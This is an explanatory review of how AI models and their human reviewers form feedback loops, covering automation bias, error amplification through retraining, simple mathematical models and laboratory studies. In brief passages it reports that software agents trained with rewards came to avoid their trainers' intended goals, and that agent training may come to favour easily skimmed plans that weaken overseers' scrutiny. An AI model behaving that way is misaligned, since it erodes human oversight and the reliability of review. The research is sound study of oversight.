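# Feedback loops between AI models and their human reviewers

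## How a model and its human reviewers come to form a loop

Many organisations that use AI models employ people to check what the models produce. Moderators confirm or overturn a model's verdicts on posts, clinicians accept or revise its draft diagnoses, and annotators fix the boxes it draws around objects in photographs. Often the organisation keeps the checked answers and trains the next version of the model on them. This creates a feedback loop, because the model's outputs influence its reviewers, whose judgements then shape the model.

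Having people correct a model's answers is appealing because checking an answer usually takes less effort than producing one, and a model that learns from its corrected mistakes should make fewer of them. But if reviewers accept the model's mistakes, or come to share them, the correction step can pass those mistakes on to the next version of the model, and perhaps make them worse.

### The four links

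A social media company that wants to keep abusive posts off its site might use a model to read each new post and propose a label, "abusive" or "acceptable". A moderator sees the post with the proposed label beside it, and approves the label or changes it. The company stores the moderator's decision. Once a month, its engineers retrain the model, updating it on the stored decisions. The updated model then proposes labels for the next month's posts, and the moderators' decisions on those posts are used in the next retraining.

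A suggestion is any model output shown to the reviewer. It is often based on a score, as explained in a guide from the TSPA, an association for people who work in trust and safety, and the company has to choose the threshold at which it acts. The model therefore affects both which posts moderators see and what they see beside them. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) describes software that uses a model's prediction to delete a post, demote it or send it to a review team, whose decisions then help to train the technology. Meta's *How technology helps prioritize review* (2022) calls this a "human-technology feedback loop" and counts it as a strength. Meta has since begun to phase in AI-led enforcement, though people still train and evaluate the models, according to its *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026).

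Reviewers can judge very quickly. *OpenVeil* (2026), which presents a tool for finding and masking people in video datasets, includes a log of review decisions on 3,194 frames, with a median time of 0.6 seconds per frame. Speed alone does not prove carelessness, since of the 6,362 boxes that software had proposed, the review removed 1,763 as false alarms, some of them drawn around calves. It added only 18 boxes, perhaps because there was little to add.

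Information is lost when labels are stored. An "abusive" label that a moderator approved in half a second looks the same in the database as one she reached after five minutes' thought. Unless the company also logs what the model suggested, nobody can tell them apart later. The absence of a mark can also be treated as a label. *A Human-ML Collaboration Framework for Improving Video Content Reviews* (Deodhar, Ma and colleagues, 2022) describes this problem in video moderation at Google. When moderators marked no violation in a video, the engineers could use its segments as examples of clean material, even though a moderator might never have watched those segments.

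The video moderation system has all four links of the loop. Its engineers trained models on moderators' labels, showed the predictions to moderators as "hints" on the video's timeline, and then used the moderators' new labels to improve the models. A later version of the interface placed segments on the timeline for moderators to accept or reject. Rejections gave the engineers explicit negative labels, where previously they had only a lack of response.

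Some organisations never take the last step of retraining the model. *Fairness Hazard Analysis for Socio-Technical Processes* (2026), a study of recruitment at two organisations, points out that in AI-supported review, a company does not teach a bought-in model anything by sending it every case with the same instructions. The company's staff may still pick up the model's habits, but without retraining, those habits have no direct way back into the model.

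### Two routes for the same error

Suppose the moderation model mistakes a reclaimed insult, friendly among the people who use it, for abuse. In one month it wrongly flags 200 such posts. The moderators overturn 150 of the flags but, being busy, approve the other 50. Those 50 posts enter the training data as examples of abuse, and the next version of the model learns from them. The error can spread through the data this way even if the moderators' standards are sound and they would have called the same posts acceptable without the model's suggestion. Their review still reduced the wrong labels from 200 to 50. Whether the remaining errors fade or build up over many rounds depends on conditions specified in mathematical models of the loop.

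A reviewer can also learn the model's error. After months of seeing "abusive" beside that word, a moderator may come to believe the word is abusive and apply the label even when the model suggests nothing. Hiding the model's suggestions can distinguish learned errors from hurried approval. Errors caused by hurried approval should disappear, but those the moderator has learned will remain and bias any "independent" check she makes.

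*Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) joins both routes. It argues that people who work alongside AI adopt its biases, that their decisions produce biased outcomes, and that these outcomes flow back into the text and feedback developers use to train the next model. Its evidence for the human half of the loop includes hiring experiments in which participants paired with a moderately biased system mirrored its racial preferences almost exactly. But choices people make while they can see the advice don't show whether their own standards have shifted. To test that, researchers have to measure judgements people make without the advice in front of them, as they did in a laboratory experiment on judging faces.

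### Three biases and one post

Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated output and to discount information that contradicts it. It can lead a moderator to approve a wrong suggestion (a commission error) or to miss a real threat because the model did not flag it (an omission error). *From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention* (2026) describes how people labelling images stop inspecting whatever the system has not flagged for review, which leads to omission errors.

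Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first value or answer one sees. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes it as people being more likely to agree with an AI system's decision when they see it before forming their own. Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek, notice or give more weight to evidence that supports what one already believes. AHRQ, the US government's agency for healthcare research, says that clinicians may scrutinise a model's output less if it matches what they already suspected.

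Suppose a moderation model rates severity from 0 to 10 and gives an 8 to the post "I am going to destroy you tonight". The thread above the post, one click away, shows two friends arranging a game of chess. A moderator who read the thread without seeing the model's score would give the post a 1.

With automation bias, the reviewer would probably enter the model's score of 8, either because she never opens the thread or because she trusts the score over what she reads. With anchoring, she would read the thread, get the joke and lower the score to around 4, which is still too high. A high number from another source might have had the same effect. The effect of confirmation bias depends on what she already believed. If she thought the writer was a bully, she would accept the 8 and find menace in the talk about chess. If she thought the forum was harmless, she would dismiss the 8, and she might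 dismiss it just as readily if the threat were real.

In practice the three mix, since a moderator who sees the model's 8 first can form a belief from it and then find support for that belief. The distinction still matters for choosing remedies. Asking for her own score before showing her the model's should weaken anchoring, but it will not remove a belief she already held.

Reviewers are right to approve a model's suggestion when it is correct, and overturning good suggestions to show independence also damages the labels. An acceptance rate therefore means little without knowing how often the suggestions were right. At Google, Deodhar and colleagues tuned the hints so that at least 40% of them would be real violations, and moderators accepted 35%. The researchers took this as a sign that the moderators were genuinely checking the hints. It is decent evidence against wholesale approval, but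 similar totals don't prove that the moderators accepted the right hints.

*Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (2026), a study of AI-generated video advertisements, found that reviewers accepted 75% of an AI judge's findings about products. The judge's precision, the share of its findings that were correct, was only 46% when the researchers scored it on labels from people who had not seen its output. The advertisements behind the 75% had no such blind labels, so the researchers could not tell how much of the acceptance was over-trust. They also noticed that seeing the findings brought reviewers closer together in how many scenes they marked. One reviewer had marked far fewer scenes than a colleague when the judge was hidden, but marked 59% of scenes when its findings were on screen, close to the others' 64%. Companies often treat agreement between reviewers as a sign of good labels, but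 when all the reviewers have seen the same suggestion, the model may have caused some of that agreement.

### From control rooms to labelling tools

Doubts about human checkers long predate AI moderation. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes industrial plants and flight decks where designers automated a process because they thought the operator was unreliable, then left the operator to monitor the automation and take control when it failed. Skills fade without use, so operators are out of practice when they have to step in, which is when the job is hardest. Monitoring is also difficult, since research cited by Bainbridge found that even highly motivated people cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

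Bainbridge also objected that if a company installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough, a human has no clear basis for deciding which of the computer's decisions to accept. She called this an "impossible task". The same problem arises wherever a company has brought in a model because it outperforms the reviewers, though her point about watching dials that rarely change may not apply to moderators, who are busier than plant operators.

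In the 1990s the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka tested such concerns in experiments on simulated flight. *Automation*, a report to NASA by Skitka, describes one in which 80 students had to respond to 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half had an automated aid that announced events and gave instructions. The experimenters warned these students that the gauges were always right but the aid could err. The aid failed to announce six events and gave wrong instructions for six others.

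Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, although the correct reading was on the same screen. Overconfidence in the aid does not explain this very well, since they estimated its reliability at about 81% when it was 94%. They still did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses against 83.68, which is a reasonable argument for keeping the aid. But where the remaining errors occur also matters for a feedback loop, and these students had come to make mistakes in the same places as the aid.

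In a second experiment, neither working with a partner nor being told to verify every directive reduced commission or omission errors. Teaching students about these errors beforehand cut commission errors from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six but left omission errors unchanged. *Automation Bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, found that professional pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits were susceptible too. Pilots who felt accountable for their performance double-checked more and erred less, although the experimenters' attempts to make pilots accountable had no significant effect. Pilots were also likely to "remember" expected cues that had not been there, which is a reason to be cautious about reviewers' own accounts of why they agreed with a model.

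The aid in these experiments did not learn from its users. Early work on interactive machine learning studied that half of the loop, in which people correct a model as it learns. Fails and Olsen, in *Interactive machine learning* (2003), proposed that users train an image classifier, look at its output and correct it. With their Crayons tool, a user painted over parts of a picture to mark foreground and background, saw how the tool separated the two, and painted again where it was wrong.

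Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues (2014), in *Power to the People*, reviewed this and later systems and found that people and systems influenced each other. Students who trained a gesture-controlled musical instrument learned to give it clearer examples, and some changed their goals to suit what it could do. A professional cellist learned while training a gesture recogniser that her bowing was less precise than she had believed. A model's influence may therefore change a person for the better, though it is harder to say whether it did so for the students who changed their goals. The review also reports that people who trained software agents with rewards and penalties gave more rewards than penalties, which in some tasks led the agents to avoid the goal their trainers had in mind.

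### Studying one direction or both

Skitka's experiments measured how an automated aid affects people, and other researchers measure how people's faulty labels affect a model, but each kind of study covers only one direction of influence. A study of the whole loop has to follow the model's suggestions into reviewers' judgements, those judgements into retraining, and the retrained model's suggestions back to the reviewers. *Human-AI coevolution* (Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2025), which is mainly about recommender systems, found only a handful of studies that analyse the loop itself. It calls for data recording, at every round, what the system recommended, how people reacted and how the developers retrained it on those reactions. Platforms own most of this data and rarely publish it.

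If reviewers accept some wrong suggestions and models learn from the wrong labels that result, errors can circulate between them. Studies that measure only one direction of influence don't show how much error circulates. Reviewers may catch most errors, a few bad labels among many good ones may barely change the model, and a retrained model makes different mistakes, to which reviewers may respond differently. Mitchell and colleagues describe a potential loop for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in many steps and ask a person for approval along the way. In this loop, tired overseers approve too readily, developers count the approvals as success, and training comes to favour confident, easily skimmed plans that invite even less thought. No one has yet measured the full loop.

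Even a system with every link of the loop in place may provide only partial evidence of how the loop affects it. In the three months after Google's moderators began to see hints, the models for three kinds of violation improved by 4.9% to 8.6% on a standard measure of accuracy. Deodhar and colleagues rightly tested the models on labels that moderators had made without model-generated segments, and the result is evidence against the idea that a loop must make a model worse. But the number of positive labels had also grown by about 12%, which could account for much of the gain, and the researchers reported no test of whether the standards moderators applied without hints had changed.

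Few studies cover the whole loop, so it makes sense to group the evidence by type. Mathematical models come first because they specify the conditions needed for errors to grow. Laboratory experiments, studies of labelling and training, and records of systems in use can then show how far those conditions hold.

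## Mathematical models of when errors grow, settle or fade

Retraining may enlarge the errors in the labels, and reviewers then remove some of the errors in the new model's suggestions. Whether errors build up over many rounds depends on the balance between these two effects. A few lines of algebra are enough to work out the possible outcomes.

### An illustrative model

Take the moderation model that its company retrains every month, and let e be the share of wrong labels in one month's batch. The retrained model is then wrong on a share a·e of new posts, where a is the factor by which training enlarges the error. With probability d, a moderator simply accepts the suggestion. Otherwise she judges the post herself and gets it wrong at her own error rate, h. The share of wrong labels in the next batch is

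next e = d·a·e + (1 − d)·h

This is an illustrative model that nobody has fitted to a real system. Its behaviour depends mostly on the product d·a, which is how much of an error remains after one trip round the loop. If d·a is below 1, errors settle at (1 − d)·h / (1 − d·a), whatever their starting level, and if it is above 1, they grow every round.

Suppose moderators err on 5% of the posts they judge themselves, and 10% of the labels in the first batch are wrong. With d = 0.7 and a = 1, errors fall to 8.5% after one round and 7.5% after two, and eventually return to 5%. Moderators who judged every post themselves would reach 5% in one round, so deference alone only delays correction. If a rises to 1.2, errors settle near 9.4%, almost twice the moderators' own rate. If d also rises to 0.9, d·a is 1.08, and more than half the labels are wrong by the seventeenth round. Errors stop growing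 only when the model is wrong about every post and the only correct labels are among the few that moderators decide themselves.

Fresh labels, made by people who have not seen the model's suggestions, reduce errors. If they make up 20% of each batch and are wrong 5% of the time, the 9.4% error rate falls to about 6.7%. They have a larger effect in the runaway case, where the error rate settles at about 10.3% instead of continuing to grow. Any share of fresh labels above about 7.4% would stop that runaway, but with a share only just above that, the error rate would settle at a very high level.

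So far h, the moderators' own error rate, has stayed at 5%. But moderators may learn the model's errors. Suppose that each month h moves a tenth of the way towards the model's error rate, and that nothing else corrects the moderators. Errors can then settle only where h equals a·e. Substituting this into the formula gives e = a·e, which is impossible for any a above 1 unless e is zero. Errors therefore grow however rarely the moderators defer. Fresh labels from the same moderators would slow this growth but not stop it, because their unaided judgement is drifting too.

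| Setting (h starts at 5%, first batch 10% wrong) | Wrong labels after 10 rounds | In the long run |
|---|---|---|
| d = 0.7, a = 1 | 5.1% | 5% |
| d = 0.7, a = 1.2 | 9.5% | 9.4% |
| d = 0.9, a = 1.2 | 28.8% | about 90% |
| d = 0.7, a = 1.2, 20% fresh labels | 6.8% | 6.7% |
| d = 0.9, a = 1.2, 20% fresh labels | 10.2% | 10.3% |
| d = 0.7, a = 1.2, moderators drift | 14.9% | keeps growing |

The company might not notice any of this if it scores the model against the labels its moderators approve. Suppose there are only two possible answers. In the runaway case, once half the labels are wrong, the next model is wrong on 60% of posts. But moderators approve 90% of its suggestions without judging them, so the model disagrees with the approved labels on only about 6% of posts. The company would therefore measure the model's accuracy as about 94%, although its true accuracy is 40%.

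### Why training can enlarge an error

Most classifiers give the more likely answer every time instead of reproducing the mix of labels in their training data, so a could be above 1. A model that copied its labels perfectly would have a = 1.

If past labels on a set of posts split 53 to 47 in favour of "abusive" and a classifier cannot tell the posts apart, it will call all of them abusive if it always picks the likelier answer. If it samples its answers in proportion to the labels, it will call 53% of them abusive and preserve the split. Real classifiers can fall in between. In the laboratory experiment on judging faces, a 53% lean in people's labels became a 65% lean in the model's answers.

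The same tendency can amplify errors or remove them. If all those posts are acceptable, 53% of the labels were wrong and the classifier raises the error rate to 100%, so a is about 1.9. If only 47% of the labels had been wrong, the classifier would have called every post acceptable, and a would be zero. In the earlier example of the reclaimed insult, moderators overturned 150 of 200 wrong flags, so a retrained model that can recognise those posts as a group should stop flagging them. If moderators had overturned only 90, the model would be expected to flag all 200 again.

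A single value of a is therefore a simplification. A model tends not to learn errors scattered thinly across many kinds of post, but when errors are the majority within one kind, it tends to apply them to all posts of that kind. Both can happen in the same model at once, so its overall accuracy may improve while one group of users gets steadily worse treatment.

### When model and reviewer err on the same cases

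Reviewers catch fewer of a model's mistakes when they tend to err on the same cases as the model. Suppose a model and a moderator each err on 10% of posts, and the moderator judges without seeing the model's suggestion. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 1% of posts (10% of 10%), so the moderator would catch 90% of the model's mistakes. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, both are wrong on 5.5% of posts, and the moderator would catch only 45%.

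The reviewer's error rate is 10% whether the pair's errors are correlated or independent, so a company that measured only that rate would see no difference. It might prefer the correlated pair, because they agree on 91% of posts, compared with 82% for the independent pair. But if it trained only on the labels they agree about, 6% of the correlated pair's labels would be wrong, compared with 1.2% of the independent pair's. Correlation also concentrates errors in the same kinds of post, where they are more likely to form a majority, which a classifier then enlarges.

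Reviewers and models may make the same mistakes because a post is hard for anyone to judge, because the model learned from the reviewers' labels, or because the reviewers have picked up the model's habits. All three make human review a weaker check on the model, but only the third is an effect of the model on its reviewers.

### A ceiling on amplified bias

*Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) contains the best-known theorem about this kind of retraining. Its motivating example is photographs on the internet, which some people tag by hand and others tag with a model, and which developers later collect to train the next model. In each round, people label m new examples without the model's help, the current model labels k more, and the developer retrains on everything gathered so far. Nobody reviews the model's labels, so they enter the training data as if reviewers had accepted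 all of them.

The theorem tracks a bias, such as the share of pictures of cooks that a model labels as women. It assumes that training is well calibrated, in the sense that the trained model's bias stays within some amount δ of the bias in its training labels, whatever those labels are, and that δ does not grow with the dataset. The model's bias then stays within δ·(m + k)/m of the bias in the original human labels, however many rounds pass, where m and k are the numbers of new labels supplied by humans and by the model in each round. This limit is 2δ if the model supplies half the new labels and 5δ if it supplies 80% of them.

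The ceiling exists because each training step adds at most δ to the bias already in the data, and new human labels dilute the bias that has built up. In the illustrative model, training multiplies the error, so errors can keep growing even when moderators supply some judgements of their own. How the model chooses its answers determines which description fits. A model that gives each answer about as often as it appears in the training data has a small δ. A model that always gives an answer found in 53% of the data has a δ of 47 points, and a ceiling several times that size is too high to limit the bias.

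The researchers tested the theorem on small pictures of animals and vehicles, half of them dogs. They began with 50,000 pictures and added 5,000 a round for 90 rounds, retraining the model from scratch each time. When the model labelled 80% of the new pictures, the share it called dogs rose by 0.8 percentage points and its accuracy rose by 1.6 points. When it labelled half, the increases were 0.3 and 2.4 points. The additional data improved accuracy more than the model's wrong labels reduced it. Tracking accuracy alone would have missed the shift towards dogs, though the shift did little harm on this task.

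Training on model-made labels was much more harmful on photographs of people doing activities such as cooking. For activities where 70% of the human labels were "female", the first model's labels were already 90% "female". After 16 rounds, the figure was 97% when most of the training labels were model-made and 95% when half were. For activities with a male majority, the model's labels shifted toward "male", so an average over all the activities could have hidden both shifts.

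The dog-picture classifier stayed stable even though it also picked the likeliest answer. As a possible explanation, Taori and Hashimoto cite a conjecture that networks which fit their training data almost perfectly reproduce the mix of labels among examples they can't tell apart, much as a sampler would. They tried to produce this effect in a small language model by overfitting it to its training text. Without overfitting, when the model wrote by searching for the most probable text, its output grew more repetitive each round, and the average number of quotation marks rose from 2.5 to 5.7, above the theorem's ceiling. With overfitting, the final average was 0.8. The 2023 version of *Data Feedback Loops* reports that overfitting also made the writing less coherent and more than doubled the amount of memorised text.

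### Simulated hospitals

*Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) simulates how doctors' responses to a model's predictions affect the labels used to train later models. The researchers trained models to predict death using records of about 31,000 intensive-care stays, in which roughly 10% of patients died. They assumed that if a model wrongly predicts a death and the doctor trusts it, the patient gets palliative care instead of treatment and dies. The hospital then records a death, and the next model learns from it.

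Under full trust, the false positive rate (the share of survivors whom the model wrongly expects to die) rose with each update. A model that the hospital never updated did better than one it kept updating on these records, but worse than one updated on clean records. In a simple model, the AUC, a standard measure of how well a model ranks patients by risk, did not reveal the problem, because the ranking stayed much the same while the cut-off between "will die" and "will survive" moved towards healthier patients.

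Partial trust slowed the rise. Varying the simulated doctors' own false positive rate between 1% and 20% made little difference, so the model's errors mattered more than the doctors'. In another version, the doctors trusted the model less as its false positive rate rose. This helped with one type of model but failed with another, because the second type kept moving its cut-off, which made it look better on the old records the doctors used to judge it.

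The simulation's conditions are harsh. The models started with a false positive rate of 20%, so in every 100 patients, about 18 were wrongly predicted to die, compared with 10 who really died. The simulation also lets a prediction cause the outcome it predicts, which removes the evidence of the mistake. In content moderation, a moderator who wrongly approves an "abusive" label does not make the post abusive, and a second moderator could still correct the label.

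Adam, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models*, studied what makes errors grow faster. They mostly assumed full automation, but in one comparison they corrected a random half of the model's false positives. This helped more than making the model cautious enough to halve its false positives. Making the model more cautious removes the borderline errors and leaves the confident ones, which are clustered together, while random correction removes some errors of every kind. The result is encouraging for human review, but real reviewers don't catch errors at random. They probably catch the obvious ones and miss the plausible ones, which would still leave a cluster of errors.

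The researchers tested three methods of finding wrong labels so that the data could be cleaned afterwards. All three worked less well on errors from the loop than on random errors, and on a set of credit records, none beat chance at finding the loop's errors. Keeping the old, clean records in the training set helped, since they act much like a supply of fresh labels. When the simulated developer threw old records away, frequent updates became more damaging.

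Adam and colleagues found that flexible networks deteriorated fastest and that standard methods of preventing overfitting helped a good deal. This appears to conflict with the work on language models, where overfitting kept the loop stable. The most likely explanation is that the two groups measured different things. A network that memorises its labels preserves their proportions, which keeps a bias steady, but it also preserves wrong labels that a simpler model would have smoothed out.

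A correct prediction can also make future data misleading when people act on it. If a model correctly warns that a patient is in danger and doctors save her, the record shows that she survived, and the warning looks like a mistake. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2021) analyses how replacing a risk score that already guides care leads to badly calibrated predictions.

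### A loop without wrong labels

Errors can grow even when every label is correct, if the model decides which cases people look at. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) showed this with an urn of coloured balls, in which each colour stands for a district. Every day someone draws a ball and puts it back, and an officer patrols the district of that colour. If the officer finds a crime, another ball of the same colour goes in, which makes a return visit more likely.

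Suppose the crime rates are 10% in district A and 11% in district B, and the urn starts half and half. The next ball added is a B with probability 0.11/(0.10 + 0.11), or 52.4%. Once B's share has risen to 52.4%, the probability that the next ball added is a B is 54.8%. This probability is always higher than B's current share, so in the long run the police go only to B. If the two rates are equal, the urn settles at a random split that depends on the balls it started with, so the split can't be used to tell that the districts are the same.

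Adding crimes reported by residents, which don't depend on where the officer goes, weakened the effect but didn't remove it. The researchers corrected for it by discarding records in proportion to how often the police visit. If the officer goes to one district 90% of the time, the system drops 90% of the crimes found there. In simulations based on two districts of Oakland, California, the uncorrected urn sent every patrol to one of them, while the corrected urn approached the right share, about 57%. The correction makes the generous assumption, which the researchers flag, that officers find crime at its true rate wherever they go.

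A moderation model that chooses which posts go to moderators can create the same kind of loop. Even if the moderators label those posts correctly, the model will keep collecting examples of abuse it already recognises and learn little about abuse it never flags. The illustrative model does not capture this problem because it treats every batch of posts as a fair sample.

### Systems that settle in the wrong place

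Researchers use the term performative prediction for forecasts that influence the outcomes they predict. A central question is whether repeated retraining reaches a stable point, where retraining a model on data it has influenced leaves it unchanged. Stability does not imply accuracy, because a model and its reviewers can settle on the same wrong answers.

Sühr, Samadi and Farronato (2024), in *A Dynamic Model of Performative Human-ML Collaboration*, study people who make decisions with a model's help. They plot the quality of the model's suggestions against the quality of the decisions people make after seeing them. The next model learns to copy those decisions, so it will be better than the last if people improve on the suggestions and worse if they make them worse. Either way, quality stops changing when the decisions are exactly as good as the suggestions.

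In the illustrative model there is at most one resting point below saturation, so a bad start only causes delay. A real curve could have several, and then a company that launches a poor first model might settle at a worse level than one that waited for a better model. The company could not easily tell, because without an independent way to check the answers, a downward spiral would look the same to it as steady improvement.

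To measure one such curve, the researchers recruited 1,408 people online to solve packing puzzles, in which they chose from 18 items to fit the most value into a knapsack of limited capacity. People without help reached 90.9% of the best possible value. Those given suggestions from a poor model, worth about 72% of the best value, still reached 89.4%, so they largely ignored the suggestions or improved on them. With the best model, whose suggestions were worth 92%, people reached 92.6%, too small a gain to distinguish from none. The researchers infer that a loop starting anywhere in the range would climb to about 92% and stay there.

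This is some of the better evidence that review can improve a weak model. But no model in the study learned from the participants. The researchers trained all six on perfect solutions, measured only how the models affected people, and inferred the loop from that single round. The puzzle also showed participants the value of each solution, information that few moderators have. Even so, some people submitted answers worth less than the suggestion beside them.

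### Trust and double counting

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) describes another danger, that people may count their own opinions twice. In its mathematical model, a group of people estimate some quantity by repeatedly taking noisy but unbiased measurements. An AI model pools their beliefs and reports the result. Each person treats the report as independent evidence, although it already includes her own earlier belief. This makes her more confident, and because the AI model learns from her confidence, its next report states the estimate with even more certainty.

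Let N be the number of participants including the AI model, λ₁ the weight the model gives to each person's belief, and λ₂ the weight each person gives to the model's. If (N − 1)·λ₁·λ₂ is at most 1, people's own measurements eventually lead the group to the truth. If the product is above 1, early errors gain weight faster than new measurements can correct them, and the group becomes certain of something false. With 100 people, this happens if both weights exceed 0.1.

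Like d·a, the expression measures how much of a belief remains after one pass through the loop. Adding people strengthens the loop in this model, whereas one would hope that more reviewers would weaken it. The result depends on nobody ever noticing the double counting. Qiu and colleagues also acknowledge that people tend to give each opinion less weight in a large group, and that fact-checking, which their model leaves out, would work against the effect.

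*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) lets trust change over time. It describes a "trust trap" in which an assistant that matches its user's preferences earns her trust, she relies on it more, and its influence then holds her to the preferences it learned earlier. If the same happened with reviewers, d would rise during a run of good suggestions and be highest when the model begins to fail. The simulation of doctors assumes the reverse, that trust falls as errors mount. Which assumption is more accurate probably depends on whether reviewers ever find out that they approved a mistake.

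Model collapse, in which models get worse as they train on model-generated data, is the limiting case with no reviewer. In the illustrative model, d is then 1 and the term (1 − d)·h disappears, so nothing corrects errors. Human review reduces the risk of collapse only to the extent that reviewers use their own judgment.

### What real reviewers do differently

The mathematical models usually give every reviewer the same chance of accepting a suggestion. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) found that annotators who liked AI less were more accurate, because they corrected more of its wrong labels. Such differences matter less if a company pools the labels. A moderator who accepts 90% of suggestions and another who accepts 50% together produce the same result as two who accept 70%. But if the first two each corrected a separate AI model, with a = 1.2, errors would keep growing in the model corrected by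 the 90% moderator and settle at about 6% in the other.

Acceptance may also depend on effort, and therefore on pay. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proposes payment and monitoring schemes for people who label with AI assistance. In the knapsack study, though, bonuses made no measurable difference to people working without suggestions, and Sühr and colleagues did not test whether bonuses would change how people used suggestions.

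A reviewer's judgement can also mix her own view with the AI model's, a case the illustrative model leaves out. Anchoring can affect her even when she reads the post, and *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) found that suggestions moved the whole distribution of people's labels towards the AI model's. This raises h even among reviewers who never approve anything blindly.

Reviewers can also improve. If moderators' own error rate fell from 5% to 3%, the 9.4% would fall to 5.6%. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) reports signs that people labelling attempts at social influence became more competent as they worked, especially those who were already experts. The signs were better-performing models and closer agreement between annotators, but agreement also rises when people come to share the same errors. Distinguishing greater competence from shared errors would require an outside standard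 of correctness, and the task was too subjective to have one.

Finally, the people whom a model judges may change their behaviour. *Automating Data Annotation under Strategic Human Agents* (Xie and Zhang, 2024) models college applicants who improve whatever the admissions model rewards. The admissions model accepts more of them, its decisions become training data, and the next model accepts applicants more readily. When there was only one human label for every twenty made by the model, the acceptance rate tended towards 100% on many of the datasets tested, whether or not the applicants deserved it. People who write abusive posts also adapt, usually to avoid being caught, so a moderation model's errors can change from month to month for reasons unrelated to its reviewers.

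## Laboratory experiments that run the loop from people to model and back

In the illustrative model, moderators' own error rate drifted towards the AI model's, closing a tenth of the gap each month, but that speed was an assumption. To measure it, researchers can train a model on people's answers, show its answers to other people, and record what those people say before they see its advice on each question.

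In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) ran the loop from people to model and back using pictures of faces. This was the first of their three main experiments, which together with the supplementary ones had 1,401 participants.

### A small lean grows and comes back

Fifty people each looked at 100 arrays of 12 faces, for half a second per array, and said whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. The researchers made the faces by blending a sad and a happy expression in known proportions, so every array had a right answer, and exactly half were more sad. Participants answered "more sad" 53% of the time. Much of this bias came from the first block of trials, where the figure was 57%. It fell to 52% in later blocks, so participants were largely correcting themselves.

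The researchers then trained an image-recognition network on all 5,000 answers and tested it on 300 new arrays, half of them sad. The network labeled 65% of all the new arrays "more sad". To find out why the bias had grown, the researchers also trained the network on other sets of labels. The table shows each bias as the number of percentage points by which "more sad" answers exceeded 50%.

| Labels used for training | Labels that were correct | Lean in the labels | Lean in the network | Network's accuracy |
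|---|---|---|---|---|
| True answers | 100% | 0 | 1 | 96% |
| True answers, with 3% switched to "more sad" | 97% | 3 | 3 | 94% |
| Participants' answers | 63% | 3 | 15 | 66% |
| Random answers with a slight lean | 50% | 3 | 50 | 50% |

The same 3-point lean stayed at 3 points when the labels were otherwise clean and rose to the maximum of 50 when they were pure noise, as expected of a classifier that can't tell the cases apart. A small bias therefore matters more when reviewers' labels are inconsistent. The network trained on participants' answers was slightly more accurate than the participants, although its lean was five times as large.

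Fifty new people then worked with this network. They first judged 150 arrays alone and answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time, showing no overall bias. On each of the next 300 arrays, they gave their own answer, saw the network's, and could then change theirs. When the network disagreed with them, they switched 33% of the time.

That switching is ordinary deference. More importantly, participants' first answers also shifted toward "more sad", from 50.7% in the first block to 61.4% in the last, with an average of 56.3%. They gave these answers before seeing the network's answer to the same array, so they could not have copied it. They had picked up a general tendency to answer "more sad".

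By the last block, participants had moved about three-quarters of the way from their own starting point to the network's 65%. A tenth of the gap per month therefore looks like a cautious estimate, at least for an unfamiliar task where people can't check the answers. The shift is also direct evidence that reviewers can learn a model's error.

### Is it the AI, or any partner?

People influence one another too, so Glickman and Sharot ran a version without a network. Fifty people studied arrays alongside earlier participants' answers and then judged new arrays themselves. They answered "more sad" 54.8% of the time, which was not reliably different from the 53% in the answers they had studied. When another 50 people worked with these answers, their own initial answers did not drift.

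This is a fairly weak test of whether people can amplify a bias because, as the researchers note, the people in the middle of the chain probably already had about the same bias. Two more groups of 50 provide a better comparison because the researchers misled them about where the answers came from.

| Source of the answers | What participants believed | Switched when the partner disagreed | Shift in their own first answers |
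|---|---|---|---|
| Network | AI | 33% | 6.4 points |
| Network | Person | 17% | 3.9 points |
| People | AI | 32% | 2.5 points |
| People | Person | 11% | 0.9 points (within chance) |

How often participants switched their answers depended mostly on what they believed about their partner. They switched about a third of the time when the partner was labelled an AI, even if the answers came from people. The drift in their own judgement depended more on the answers themselves, and the network's answers were more biased than people's. Believing that the partner was an AI also increased the drift as the trials went on. A company that tracks how often moderators defer to its model would therefore not learn much about how far the moderators' own standards are changing.

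### Accurate, biased and noisy advice

In the second experiment, 120 people saw a cloud of moving dots and estimated what percentage were moving from left to right. The researchers wrote three simple algorithms for this experiment rather than training a model on people's responses. One always gave the correct percentage, one overstated it by 25 points on average, and one was wrong by about as much but in either direction at random. Participants gave an estimate, decided how much weight to put on the algorithm's answer, and only then saw that answer.

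Working with the accurate algorithm reduced participants' average error from 15.0 points to 13.5. With the biased algorithm, their estimates leaned to the right by 2.7 points, up from 0.6 at the start. The noisy algorithm produced no detectable lean. In follow-up studies, 50 people worked only with the biased algorithm for five blocks and another 50 only with the accurate one. Both effects were larger, with estimates leaning by 5.0 points on average and error falling by about 3.6.

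People seem to learn whatever is consistent in a model's answers, right or wrong, and to learn little from its random mistakes. If the model is better than its reviewers, they may improve by working with it. But systematic errors are more dangerous than random ones, and an average error rate can hide this difference, since the biased and noisy algorithms were equally inaccurate. The participants' own average error also hardly changed while they worked with the biased algorithm, although their estimates had begun to show a bias.

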